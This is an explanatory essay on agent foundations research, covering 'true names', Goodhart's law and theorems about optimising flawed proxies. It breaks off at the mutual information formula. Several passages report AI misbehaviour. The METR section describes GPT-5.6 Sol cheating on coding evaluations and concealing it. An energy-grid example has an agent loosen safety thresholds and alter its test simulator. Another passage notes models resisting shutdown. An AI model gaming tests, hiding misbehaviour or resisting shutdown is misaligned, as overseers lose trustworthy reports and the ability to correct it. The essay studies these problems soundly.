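# Why agent foundations research looks for "true names" of agency, optimisation and goals

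## What agent foundations researchers mean by a true name

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what the people who build or use it intend. One person can ask another to book a cheap flight and leave most of the meaning unsaid, but a machine that searches through millions of options needs a statement of the goal, and may well find options its writer never considered. Benthall and Clark (2025), in *Validity Is What You Need*, equate alignment, in its technical sense, with specifying a system's goals. They see a further difficulty in checking that a finished system is trying to do what its user wants.

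Much alignment research is applied work in which people train, test and inspect existing AI models to make them behave as intended. Agent foundations is more theoretical. Its researchers try to describe mathematically what agents are and how they model, value and act on a world they are part of. As a first definition, an agent is anything that tries to make what it wants happen. *Agent Foundations*, the Alignment Forum's short introduction to the field, lists some of the open questions, including how a mind can reason about a world too large for it to consider in full, and how it can reason when it does not know everything that follows from its own beliefs. For example, a chess player can know every rule and still be unable to tell whether White has a forced win. Both questions concern the world model, a system's internal representation of how its surroundings work, which has to fit inside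 a small part of what it represents. Some researchers think alignment cannot succeed until someone clears up these confusions, while others prefer more ordinary engineering.

*Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* (Altair, 2025) contrasts the field with both science and mathematics. Scientists judge a theory by whether it matches observations and predicts new ones. Mathematical theorems have to follow from axioms, but they need not correspond to anything in the world. Agent foundations researchers prove theorems, but a theorem about "agents" is useful to them only if the word refers to the same things inside the theorem as outside it. The idea of a true name is an attempt to say what that would require.

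### Scores, proxies and pressure

A utility function scores outcomes, with higher scores for preferred ones. For a chess program, the function is easy to write: one for a win, a half for a draw and zero for a loss. Nobody can write a comparable function for "a helpful answer" or "a good life", so developers use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they care about. Human approval is the obvious candidate. People mark an AI's answers as good or bad, and developers train the system to produce answers that get good marks.

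How far a proxy can be trusted depends on how strongly a process selects for outcomes that score high on it. This strength is called optimisation pressure. A training run that adjusts a model over millions of scored answers applies far more of it than a person picking the best of three drafts. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its target once something optimises it, and agent foundations researchers look for true names in response to this problem.

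### The definition, and a correction to it

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who posts online as johnswentworth, gave the term its present use in 2022. The phrase may come from folklore, where knowing a thing's true name gives a person power over it. Wentworth was writing for newcomers puzzled that some alignment researchers insist on asking questions such as what it means for a part of the world to do optimisation. He thought his explanation mostly failed to convey the intuitions, but it has become the usual reference.

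In *Why Agent Foundations?*, Wentworth (2022) defines a true name as a mathematical formulation of an intuitive concept that is robust enough to keep working as intended when something optimises hard against it. He also defines it as a mathematical formulation that "robustly generalizes as intended", meaning that it still picks out the right things in situations unlike those in which people first tried it. He connects the two definitions by treating Goodhart's law as a kind of generalisation failure. Optimisation drives a system into unfamiliar situations, where a proxy that fitted familiar ones no longer fits. The second definition is broader, since circumstances can also change without optimisation pressure.

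If a true name carries over from case to case, a researcher should be able to examine many different instances of a concept and extract the same mathematics from each. Wentworth calls true names in some sense the easiest possible things to find, because they turn up everywhere, although he says in the same post that the skill of finding them is rare.

For alignment, the most directly useful true name would be one for human values. Failing that, Wentworth would accept a pointer to values, a specification that doesn't state human values but from which they could be worked out. He also wants true names for "optimiser" and "goal", so that researchers could inspect a trained system for an inner optimiser. This is a part of the system that itself searches for ways to reach some objective, which may not be the one its developers trained the system on.

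To pass what he calls the real acid test, someone has to show, by both proof and experiment, that systems satisfying the formal condition also have the other properties people intuitively expect of the concept. Suppose a researcher defines an agent purely by its pattern of choices. People also expect agents to have a world model, or some picture of their surroundings, but the definition does not mention one. A theorem that anything with that pattern of choices must contain a world model would therefore count in the definition's favour. The theorem would rest on assumptions, and experiments on real systems would show whether those assumptions hold anywhere that matters. A good track record alone is weaker evidence, since past successes may all have depended on some shared circumstance that nobody wrote down, whereas a proof comes with its conditions stated.

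The test still requires judgement about which properties people expect. People may disagree considerably about the properties of a "goal", though they eventually came to largely agree on those of "force" and "information".

Wentworth originally wrote "sufficiently precise" where the post now has "sufficiently robust" (the summary at the end still has "precisely enough"). He changed it after a commenter objected that precision can mean the opposite of generality, which true names seem to need. The commenter thought robustness to optimisation pressure was much closer but still not right, because it looks like a consequence of being a true name, just as being hard to push is a consequence of inertia and a poor definition of it. Wentworth basically agreed that robustness is not the true name of true names, though he thought it might be a sufficient condition.

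The commenter claimed that every true name is robust. Wentworth suggested that the converse might also hold, so that every robust formulation is a true name. If both are right, the two descriptions cover exactly the same formulations, and researchers can use robustness as a test for true names. Neither claim explains what makes a formulation robust, so by the field's own standard "true name" is still a working definition.

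### Force

Wentworth's fullest illustration, given in reply to a reader, is of someone in 1665 who wants to turn the feeling of pushing and pulling into a quantity. This person knows from everyday experience that heavier things take more of a push to get moving, and that a stronger push speeds a thing up faster. They can measure a pull with a spring, which stretches further when pulled harder. But so far the measurement describes only the spring, and they still need a reason to expect it to mean anything for a cart or a planet.

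Force equals mass times acceleration, and this relation is stable. If a spring stretched to a fixed mark accelerates a one-kilogram block across smooth ice at two metres per second squared, the relation predicts that the same stretch will give a two-kilogram block half that acceleration. The prediction is correct, and the relation keeps holding for other springs and other objects. After enough of these tests, nobody thinks of force as a fact about springs. Wentworth claims that people often recognise a true name in this way, by finding that it has a robust relation to the true names of other things. For mathematical concepts such as probability, the evidence comes mostly from proof instead of experiment.

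Landsman (2025) takes a compatible view in *Rigour from rules*, arguing from the philosophy of physics that definitions give physical concepts a precise meaning by setting rules for their use within the models of a theory. On that account, "force" became exact together with the concepts around it rather than on its own. The history fits this account better than it fits Wentworth's, in which the true name of mass was more or less available by 1665. Newton published his definition of mass in 1687, in the same book as his laws of motion.

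Force is a good example of generalisation but a weaker example of robustness under pressure, because nobody in the seventeenth century stood to gain by making spring readings differ from the actual forces. Physicists also know that F = ma, with a fixed mass, fails for objects moving close to the speed of light. This does not disqualify it under Wentworth's test, which aims at a clear idea of how far a formulation generalises. A true name can therefore have limits, as long as people know what they are.

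### Working definitions of an agent

Computer scientists already have working definitions of an agent, which are good enough for present experiments or engineering but are not claimed to hold outside them. The best known comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. This definition includes thermostats. Benthall and Clark report that the textbook then distinguishes agents from mere programs because agents operate under their own control, persist over time, adapt to change and take on goals, and that a rational agent acts to achieve the best expected outcome.

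This definition is useful because it gives a designer a list of things to settle before building anything (what the machine can detect, what it can do, and what counts as success). It also lets one book describe a chess program and a delivery robot in the same terms. The definition includes thermostats, but that isn't a flaw given its purpose.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and reward, has a more mathematical version. An agent finds itself in a state *x*, chooses an action *a*, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Its goal is its reward: it is to collect as much as possible over time. The Bellman equation expresses this:

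$$V(x) = \max_{a \in \Gamma(x)} \{ F(x, a) + \beta V(T(x, a)) \}$$

Here *V(x)* is the value of being in state *x*, and Γ(*x*) is the set of actions available there. *F(x, a)* is the immediate reward for taking action *a*, *T(x, a)* is the state that follows, and β, a number between zero and one, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, for the best available action. For a small enough problem, a programmer can start with any guess for *V*, put it into the right-hand side to get a better guess, and repeat until the values stop changing. The programmer can then use these values to find the best action in every state. Researchers can prove that such procedures work, and they can compare two learning algorithms on the same task without disagreeing about what "better" means.

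Nobody can use the equation to find out whether something is an agent, because there are, as Benthall and Clark remark, "many trivial ways to satisfy a Bellman equation". For example, a stone on a hillside behaves optimally if we assign a reward of one to whatever it does at each moment and zero to anything else it might have done. Each of its states then has a value of 1/(1 − β). The same method works for any object and any behaviour. Benthall and Clark also point out that chatbots trained on users' approval already count as agents under this definition.

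Their remedy is to define "agentic AI" more narrowly, as a way of delivering software that carries out several steps of work inside a business. They acknowledge that this definition excludes an autonomous robot that explores the deep sea and collects unknown creatures. The definition is sensible for a company deciding what to buy, but it would be a poor starting point for finding out what robots, people and trained neural networks have in common.

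One of Wentworth's readers asked why alignment should be any different from reinforcement learning, where researchers extend the framework all the time without worrying about whether "agent", "action" and "reward" are true names. Wentworth's argument suggests a reply. Those researchers choose the reward themselves and can usually see when an experiment has gone wrong, whereas an alignment researcher wants to know what an already trained system is pursuing. Answering "its reward" doesn't help, because the framework simply defines reward as the agent's goal, and people worry that the system has learned some other goal while its behaviour still looks fine.

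### A formula that does not match its concept

The stone shows that a definition can be fully mathematical and still miss the concept. *What's So Bad About Ad-Hoc Mathematical Definitions?*, by Wentworth, illustrates this with a story set in the early twentieth century. Scientists want to measure how much information one variable contains about another, such as how much a noisy thermometer reading reveals about an engine's actual temperature. The statistician Karl Pearson proposes the square of his correlation coefficient. This is reasonable, because the number is zero when the variables are independent and one when either is a straight-line function of the other.

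Suppose *X* takes the values −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability, and *Y* is the square of *X*. Anyone who knows *X* knows *Y* exactly. Yet the average of *X* is zero, and so is the average of *X* times *Y*, because the contributions from −1 and 1 cancel. Their Pearson correlation is therefore zero, as if *X* contained no information about *Y*. Mutual information, the number of bits you learn about one variable from knowing the other, is about 0.92 here, and it is zero only when the variables are independent.

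Statistics classes warn that two variables can have zero correlation and still be dependent. This matters more when someone has a reason to look for the remaining dependence. *Why Agent Foundations?* gives the example of an engineer who makes sure that a device's stray radio signal has zero correlation with the secret signals inside it. An adversary still recovers information about the secrets by using more complicated statistics.

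Wentworth objects to the formula for correlation because someone picked it for a few agreeable properties that many other formulas share, though he finds no fault with the mathematics itself. He wants a set of intuitive arguments that together determine a single formula, as a set of equations can determine a single solution. He treats this as separate from rigour. The early users of calculus worked with infinitely small quantities that had no rigorous foundation, but he considers those less ad hoc, at least at first, than the careful definitions that later replaced them, because they stayed closer to the idea. In *When Are Circular Definitions A Problem?*, Wentworth (2024) says that choosing a mathematical definition often takes some conceptual work before any formalism, and he advises people who are not about to do mathematics to drop their definitions and give examples.

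### Carnap's explication

The idea of a true name resembles what Rudolf Carnap, in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), called "explication", which means replacing a vague everyday concept with an exact one. His examples include replacing "warm" with temperature, and the everyday concept of fish with the zoologist's, which excludes whales. He asked that the new concept be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and, where possible, simple. By fruitful he meant useful for stating many general laws. *Definitions Definitions Do We Need Them* (2010), a post on R. J. Lipton's blog, gives an example of a definition that is exact and simple but not fruitful. A prime *p* is "special" when *p* + 2 and *p* + 4 are also prime. One of those three numbers is always divisible by three, so the only special prime is 3 and the definition leads to no further results.

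A true name has to meet all of Carnap's demands, including a stricter version of the first. Carnap asked that the new concept work in most of the cases where people had used the old one, and he otherwise allowed considerable differences. Zoologists could stop counting whales as fish because nothing was searching for ways to exploit the omission. If a powerful system optimises a formal version of "human values", it may get high scores precisely by exploiting a similar omission, and the cases that matter are mostly ones that no human has yet had reason to describe.

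Carnap also held that explications are more or less satisfactory, never simply correct or incorrect. Researchers who look for *the* true name of agency, and expect their arguments to lead to one formula, assume that agency has a correct formulation.

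## Why approximate definitions fail under strong optimisation

Wentworth's case for looking for true names comes down to four premises:

1. Proxies fail when something optimises them hard.
2. A powerful AI will optimise hard against whatever definitions its safety rests on.
3. Some formulations do not fail in this way.
4. Nobody can count on finding safe methods by luck, or by trying things and seeing what goes wrong.

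If all four premises are true, people who want to build powerful AI safely need formulations of the kind in premise 3, and somebody has to look for them. Premises 1 and 2 are about optimisation itself, and without them a working definition would be enough. Premise 1 is better read as a claim about the proxies people choose because they work well enough in ordinary cases, since premise 3 would be false if premise 1 covered every proxy. Wentworth supports premise 3 with examples such as mutual information. A believer in ordinary engineering has most reason to reject premise 4.

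### Nails and labels

*Why Agent Foundations?* illustrates premise 1 with a story about a Soviet nail factory. Planners told the factory to make as many nails as possible, rewarding high numbers and punishing low ones. Within a few years it was producing huge numbers of tiny nails that were of little use. The planners switched to rewarding total weight, and a few years later the factory was making big, heavy nails that were more like lumps of steel. Both measures were sensible at first, because a factory that makes more nails or uses more steel is probably producing more that people can use, as long as nobody is thinking about the measure. The managers broke that connection by looking for the easiest way to raise the number, and they did the same when the planners changed the measure.

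Wentworth then considers training an AI on human labels of good and bad, which he calls the obvious stupid idea for aligning it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is one version of this. He sees two main ways for the idea to go wrong.

One reason approximate definitions fail is that people sometimes label bad things as good. Training favours whatever gets the label, so the AI ends up pursuing what looks good to people. In everyday life this matters little, because most things that look good to someone would still look good if they knew more. Optimisation pressure widens the gap between what looks good and what is good. Wentworth's mild example is food made for Instagram, such as a burger arranged like a bouquet of flowers that is awkward to eat and doesn't taste of much. His extreme example is a "Potemkin village world", which a powerful AI has designed to look amazing, with nothing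 behind the facade. It might not even contain living people, since real people sometimes look unhappy, even when they are happy, and would get bad labels.

The other problem is wrong generalisation, which can happen even if every label is correct. The AI may learn a goal that agreed with the labels during training but doesn't agree with them elsewhere. For example, evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, yet humans use condoms. Someone who watched our ancestors before contraception existed would have had little reason to suspect that they wanted anything other than reproductive fitness.

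Both failures are hard to notice because the results look good at first glance. Neither is obviously terrible by itself, since the AI still behaves more or less well in situations like those in training. Wentworth claims that optimisation pressure turns this passable behaviour into bad behaviour. The mathematics supports this claim, but only under certain conditions.

### Errors that stay small

Let *u* be the true utility function and *û* a proxy for it, and suppose that for every possible option the two differ by at most ε. Someone chooses the option that scores highest on the proxy. In the worst case, the proxy is ε too high for the option they chose and ε too low for the option that was really best, so they lose at most 2ε. If *x̂* is the chosen option and *x\** the best one, then

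$$u(\hat{x}) \ge \hat{u}(\hat{x}) - \varepsilon \ge \hat{u}(x^*) - \varepsilon \ge u(x^*) - 2\varepsilon$$

For example, if a proxy for well-being on a hundred-point scale is never wrong by more than one point, a perfect optimiser loses at most two points by using it, and more optimisation pressure does not raise that limit.

A proxy can only fail badly if it isn't even roughly right for some options, such as a factory that makes something like thumbtacks. Wentworth gave this argument to a reader who doubted that any real system could satisfy a true name exactly. It explains why he blames Goodhart's law on poor generalisation and not on approximation.

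This makes the search for true names less hopeless than it may sound, because a formulation can be inexact as long as its errors are small on every option. But nobody can check a proxy on every option, and the average error can be low even when the worst-case error is large.

### Thin and heavy tails

Often nobody can promise that the error has a limit, only that large errors are rare. The simplest model of this situation treats the proxy as value plus noise. Suppose value *V* and noise *N* are independent, and both follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation one). An option's proxy score is *V* + *N*. Since *V* and *N* have the same distribution, each accounts on average for half of any given score:

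$$E[V \mid V + N = u] = \frac{u}{2}$$

An option with a score of 4 therefore has an expected value of only 2. The highest-scoring of a million options has an expected value of about 3.4, compared with about 4.9 if the choice could be made by value directly. The proxy still works despite this loss, because selecting harder always increases the expected value. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses models of this kind and finds only a very weak Goodhart's law when the noise is normal.

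The result depends on how rare extreme noise is. Normal distributions have thin tails, so very large values almost never occur. If the noise instead exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*² for every *x* above one, one option in a hundred has noise above 10, while fewer than one in 10²³ has a value above 10. A very high score then almost always comes from noise. Options that score above 10 have an average value of about 0.2, and those that score above 100 average about 0.02. Past a certain point, selecting harder lowers the average value of the chosen options, and in the limit it is no better than picking at random. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* reports a strong Goodhart's law, in which higher scores among the top options go with lower values, when the noise follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal.

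*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applies this distinction to training on human feedback. Developers usually penalise the model for moving too far from the original model, hoping to stop it from exploiting errors in the reward. They measure the distance by KL divergence, which quantifies how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the errors have light tails, loosening the penalty lets the best policies achieve arbitrarily high true utility. If the errors have heavy tails, some policies get arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model.

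Kwa and colleagues also adapted a search method to measure the tails of reward models, and found them consistent with light-tailed error. This counts against a sweeping version of premise 1, since these real proxies seem to lack the property that would make them fail catastrophically in the theoretical model. The finding may not hold for future sources of reward, because heavy-tailed distributions are common in the real world.

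The independence assumption also matters a lot. In these models the noise is fixed before the search begins, like errors in a printed price list, whereas the nail factory's managers produced the errors themselves.

### Four kinds of failure

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant sorted such failures into four kinds, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both summarise. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy and the goal don't correlate perfectly. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, a team that drafts basketball players by height alone will get tall players but not the best ones. The calculation with normal noise is also an example of regressional Goodhart. This kind is the easiest to deal with, because the team can expect less from each player than their height suggests.

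In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the proxy outside the range in which it was related to the goal. Height is an advantage in basketball among people who can run and jump, but a search for the tallest person in the world may find someone whose height comes from an illness that makes running and jumping difficult. This failure is harder to anticipate because it doesn't appear in data from ordinary players.

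Causal Goodhart happens when two things are correlated but neither causes the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of long answers. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to favour length. Selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no better.

In adversarial Goodhart, someone deliberately manipulates the proxy, as the nail factory's managers did. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured how a learned reward and a more trusted "gold" score diverged as optimisation increased. Its experiments did not cover adversarial Goodhart because the models of 2022 were not capable enough to carry out deliberate manipulation, so the paper advised caution about extrapolating its curves to stronger models.

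### A measurement that depended on cheating

In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure what OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could do (METR, 2026). Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gave the model more than a hundred coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR then estimated the model's "50% time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model succeeds at in half of its attempts.

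METR counts it as cheating when a model raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. The estimated time horizon depended heavily on what to do about these attempts:

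| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the confidence interval is so wide. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, METR believed the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. It also notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how much a model cheats. METR discloses that OpenAI had to review and approve the report, but says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

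"Gets a passing score" is a reasonable working definition of solving a programming task if a model can only pass by writing a good program. METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol changed by a factor of more than twenty depending on how people scored the attempts in which it cheated. This is good evidence for premise 1 as it applies to fixed, automatic scores. It is weaker evidence about human judgement, because METR's staff could recognise the cheating they found as cheating. But they could not rescore cheating they missed, and METR says it might worry more if later models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because those models might have learned to evade detection.

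### Proxies that leave something out

The problem with a test score may just be that it is crude, so a developer might hope to do better by giving an AI a much fuller account of human values. Starting with a proxy that leaves something out helps show how much fuller that account would have to be.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) examines a model that Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell introduced in 2020. In this model, a state of the world is a list of features. More of each feature is better, but limited resources mean that not all of them can be high at once. The proxy covers only some of the features, and maximising it drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level. If an omitted feature were any higher, the optimiser could reduce it a little and use the freed resources to increase a feature the proxy includes.

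Suppose we value happiness *x* and beauty *y* equally, so that true utility is *x* + *y*, and resources allow any combination with 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. If we measure and maximise only happiness, we end up with about 4.25 units of it and no beauty. True utility falls from 6 to about 4.25 if we started with three units of each, but rises slightly, from 4, if we started with two.

Maximising a proxy is therefore not always harmful. Neth proposes that it is harmful under a condition he calls Actual Balance. The condition holds when some feature missing from the proxy is above its minimum today, and its fall to that minimum would make the world worse than it is now, whatever else improved. The condition seems plausible for many things people care about, such as health or friendship. It also fits Neth's example of an academic department that maximises its number of publications until none of the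 papers is worth reading. His results concern only the long run, so they don't indicate how soon the harm would begin.

### Proxies that are almost right

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers proxies that are much closer to human values. In its model, researchers train an agent until its value function passes some test of similarity to the human one, and then release it. As the agent's optimising power increases without limit, it becomes almost certain to reach an outcome that it values about as highly as possible. The paper calls a value function catastrophic if this unlimited increase always brings expected human value down to the worst level in the model, whatever the starting point or method of optimisation.

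In their simplest version, there are finitely many states, and the test guarantees that the agent's values differ from human values in at most a fraction β of them. In their example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction, and two approaching trains will crash if both turn.

| Switches | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
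| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is right about three states out of four, and a weak optimiser with these values might do little harm, but a strong one will crash the trains. Cross and colleagues prove that if humans consider no state perfect, a catastrophic value function can pass the test whenever the test allows a single mistake, which means whenever β is at least one divided by the number of states. Twenty switches give more than a million states, so even a β of one in a million allows a mistake. The result is less severe if humans consider some states perfect, because a catastrophic agent then generally has to be wrong about all of those states and at least one other.

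The second version has a continuous range of states, and the test allows for small differences. It guarantees that the probability of the agent's values differing from human values by more than a tolerance α is less than β. A catastrophic value function can pass this test however small α and β are. The proof constructs one by adding a very thin spike to the human value function at the state humans like least, along with some smaller adjustments. Random checks will almost never land on the spike, but a strong optimiser will go to it.

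The spike can exist because the test only limits how often large errors occur. In the 2ε calculation, the errors are small everywhere, so there can't be a spike. Testing an AI on a sample of situations can show that large errors are rare in similar situations, but not that there are none. A proof could in principle show that. This is probably the paper's strongest support for seeking mathematical formulations of values, although it doesn't show that such formulations exist.

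In the third version, the agent cares about everything that humans care about and always prefers more of it, but weighs these things differently than humans do. For example, a restaurant's agent that cares about both the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction may buy the cheapest ingredients and serve as many meals as possible to customers who hate them. It won't waste resources, though, since it always moves towards states in which nothing can improve without something else getting worse. How bad things can get depends on the worst of those states, and a total catastrophe requires a rather unnatural set of possibilities.

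All these theorems show that catastrophic proxies exist, not that they are likely. Cross and colleagues call the proxy with the spike "not particularly natural", and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Calculating the probability of catastrophe would require knowing which value functions training tends to produce. If training favours simple functions, it may rarely produce spikes, but nobody has a precise enough account of this tendency to calculate how rarely.

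They also draw a different practical lesson from Wentworth's. They would rather limit optimisation pressure, for example by building quantilisers, than rely on training before release. A quantiliser selects from the top few per cent of actions instead of always taking the best one, so it is less likely to land on a spike.

### How much a designer would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a safe objective would have to contain. In their setup, a designer gives an agent a fixed objective that scores outcomes regardless of the actions that led to them. The agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected score.

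In one model, a catastrophe is any result below a chosen threshold between the results of two robots. The first has an untrained neural network and no information about the world or what its designer wants, so it falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is superintelligent and pursues an arbitrary goal. It has a great deal of information about the world, and may rearrange the world into something that people would find almost worthless. The danger in this model therefore comes from competence, because an agent has to be very capable to do worse than the first robot.

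Their main theorem gives a lower limit on the mutual information between the designer's true preferences *r\** and the proxy *r̂*:

$$I(r^*; \hat{r}) \ge \frac{1}{p} \, D\left(V^\dagger \,\|\, \bar{V} + \bar{\sigma}/2\right)$$

*V*† is the safety threshold. *V̄* and *σ̄* are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when a capable agent pursues the best goal that anyone could choose without knowing the designer's preferences or the environment. *D* is the KL divergence between two coin flips that land heads with the probabilities in the brackets, and it increases as safe outcomes become rarer. Each outcome has an average chance that an agent who knew its environment could bring it about, and *p* is the highest of these averages. A low *p* raises the limit because any single safe outcome the designer identifies may turn out to be impossible, so the designer needs a list long enough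 to include one that the agent can achieve.

Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with a coding agent that runs the software for an energy grid. Its objective rewards it for few outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. A designer could forbid both changes after seeing them, much as the Soviet planners changed their targets, but couldn't list every such strategy in advance. Marklund and colleagues estimate that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the list might need to include millions or billions of outcomes.

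These figures are guesses, and the limit is very sensitive to them. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, *V̄* + *σ̄*/2 is 0.01 for the arbitrary goal, and *p* is one in a billion. The formula then gives about 2.3 billion bits, or roughly 290 megabytes, which is tiny compared with the data used in machine learning. The limit becomes prohibitive only if safe outcomes are enormously rarer, or harder to attain, than this calculation assumes.

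The theorem also assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other. So a designer who says that a world full of healthy people is good gives no information about a world that differs only by one grain of sand. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version in which outcomes are grouped and all outcomes in a group have the same value. They argue that grouping helps little if similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. But the value of one group is still no evidence about the value of another, whereas people's preferences about one kind of situation are usually evidence about their preferences in others. Whether the theorem applies to real AI may well depend on how much a learning system can exploit this.

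The paper's last result, Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging. However little information the designer can give, some proxy and some level of optimisation pressure together do better than the harmless baseline, provided that some of the baseline policies are better than others. Pressure here means the weight on the proxy score relative to a penalty for departing from the baseline. Developers already do something similar when they keep a model close to its original version or stop training early. The paper also suggests updating the objective as the agent works, which its theorems don't cover. Limiting an agent's capabilities also limits how useful it can be.

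### Would an AI look for flaws in its own values?

The theorems assume that an agent pushes its proxy as far as it can. Marklund and colleagues point out that this may not describe the AI systems people use. Developers usually freeze a system after training it, and a frozen system isn't explicitly optimising an objective, although it might behave as if it were. So Premise 2 needs a further reason to expect that a powerful AI will put optimisation pressure on the definitions meant to keep it safe.

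Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that it often won't. He imagines a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. She could make the child care about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work, or about working hard. A child who cares about her judgement benefits from any plan that gets a good judgement, including deceiving her. If the child is clever enough, the mother needs a way of judging that gives the right answer for every plan the child could think of. A child who cares about working hard doesn't want to deceive her, since that wouldn't get any work done.

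Turner sees values as many influences on decisions, each applying in certain situations. Someone who likes sweets might reach for them when they see them, plan to get some when hungry and salivate on hearing the word. If they stopped salivating, they would still like sweets. On this view, values don't have to be perfect, because the person uses them to search for plans and isn't searching for flaws in them or for whatever activates them most strongly. An AI that valued diamonds could predict that tricking itself into believing it had diamonds would not produce any, so it would have no reason to try.

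Turner accepts that such an AI would still make mistakes. Anyone who chooses the highest-rated of several options is likely to have overrated it, which is known as the optimiser's curse. If Turner were choosing between three research projects and was grumpy while considering one, he might pick the wrong project, but he doesn't expect that mistake to be fatal. The curse becomes dangerous when a system searches a vast number of plans for the highest-rated one.

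Critics replied that this comparison is uneven, because giving an AI exactly the right values seems about as unrealistic as giving it a perfect judge. If both are flawed, one AI manipulates its judge, and the other competes with humans for resources to spend on its own slightly inhuman values. Turner answers that small flaws in values need not be disastrous, as an AI with a decent person's current values might do about as well as one with the values that person would have after ideal reflection. Another critic argued that the way an AI thinks doesn't settle the matter, because a useful AI's plans are heavily selected, and anyone proposing an alignment method has to explain why that selection favours good outcomes.

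Turner's objection succeeds against premise 2 as it stands. An AI that already shares our aims has no reason to look for loopholes in them, and the 2ε calculation and the catastrophic spikes concern systems that search for the highest score. But an AI's safety also depends on definitions outside its own values, such as the rewards used in training and the tests run before release. Training reinforces whatever gets rewarded, including behaviour that only looks good. Turner argues that even if developers have to be very careful about rewards in the situations that actually arise, this is far easier than getting them right for every situation an AI could imagine. That leaves a narrower version of premise 2, on which an AI may exploit flaws in the definitions other people apply to it, as GPT-5.6 Sol did with METR's tasks.

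A defender of Wentworth's approach made a similar point in the comments on his post. Wentworth's example of a device that must not leak secrets by radio suggests that alignment means containing a hostile AI, and a reader objected that no real device leaks exactly nothing. The defender replied that the plan is to build systems that are on our side and use their own abilities to keep things on course, rather than to contain an AI that is already against us. He said such systems won't exploit every small flaw. He also admitted that Wentworth had not given an argument for why guessing true names might achieve this.

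On this view, premise 2 mainly concerns the time before an AI is on our side, or before anyone can tell whether it is. During that time, developers need a way to distinguish an AI that shares their aims from one that only behaves as if it does. Once they have identified an AI that shares their aims, they can tolerate less precise definitions. True names would then be needed for a narrower task than controlling an unlimited adversary, though possibly not a much easier one.

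Neth considers "chill optimization", in which people limit the optimisation pressure from outside the system. They choose the best proxy they can find and let a system optimise it. When things start getting worse, they stop it, look for a better proxy and try again. They only need to know whether true utility is rising or falling, not measure it. This method may not lead to the best outcome, and things might get worse from the start, but it prevents a bad proxy from doing unlimited damage.

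Neth thinks this remedy is plausible both in public policy, where a government can drop a target that is doing harm, and for AI. It requires that an AI lets people switch it off. There is some evidence that current language models resist being shut down, although Neth notes that it is unclear how much of this is role-play. People must also notice the harm in time, when the effects may be delayed or have other causes. This is harder if the AI hides what it is doing, and METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to conceal its misbehaviour. If both conditions hold, premise 2 is much less worrying, because the AI never gets to optimise a bad proxy for long.

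## Formal concepts that held up under attack, and some that did not

Wentworth's third premise is that some formulations survive strong optimisation. A single example would prove it, and he offers mutual information. The premise gives agent foundations researchers more hope if there are many other examples, and if those examples closely resemble "agent" or "goal". A commenter defending Wentworth's post suggested judging the idea on a range of cases. Cryptography and data privacy are good places to look for them, because researchers in those fields routinely try to break each other's definitions.

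### The leaking radio

Suppose the secret in Wentworth's leaking device is a voltage *X* of −1, 0 or 1, each equally likely, and an adversary outside can detect only the power of the emission, *Y* = *X*². *X* and *Y* are uncorrelated, so the device passes the engineer's test for zero correlation. Before listening, the adversary has a one-in-three chance of guessing *X*. After listening, the adversary knows that *X* is 0 when *Y* is 0, and has an even chance of guessing correctly when *Y* is 1. The overall chance of a correct guess rises to two in three.

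The definition of mutual information compares how often each pair of values occurs with how often it would occur if the two variables were independent:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

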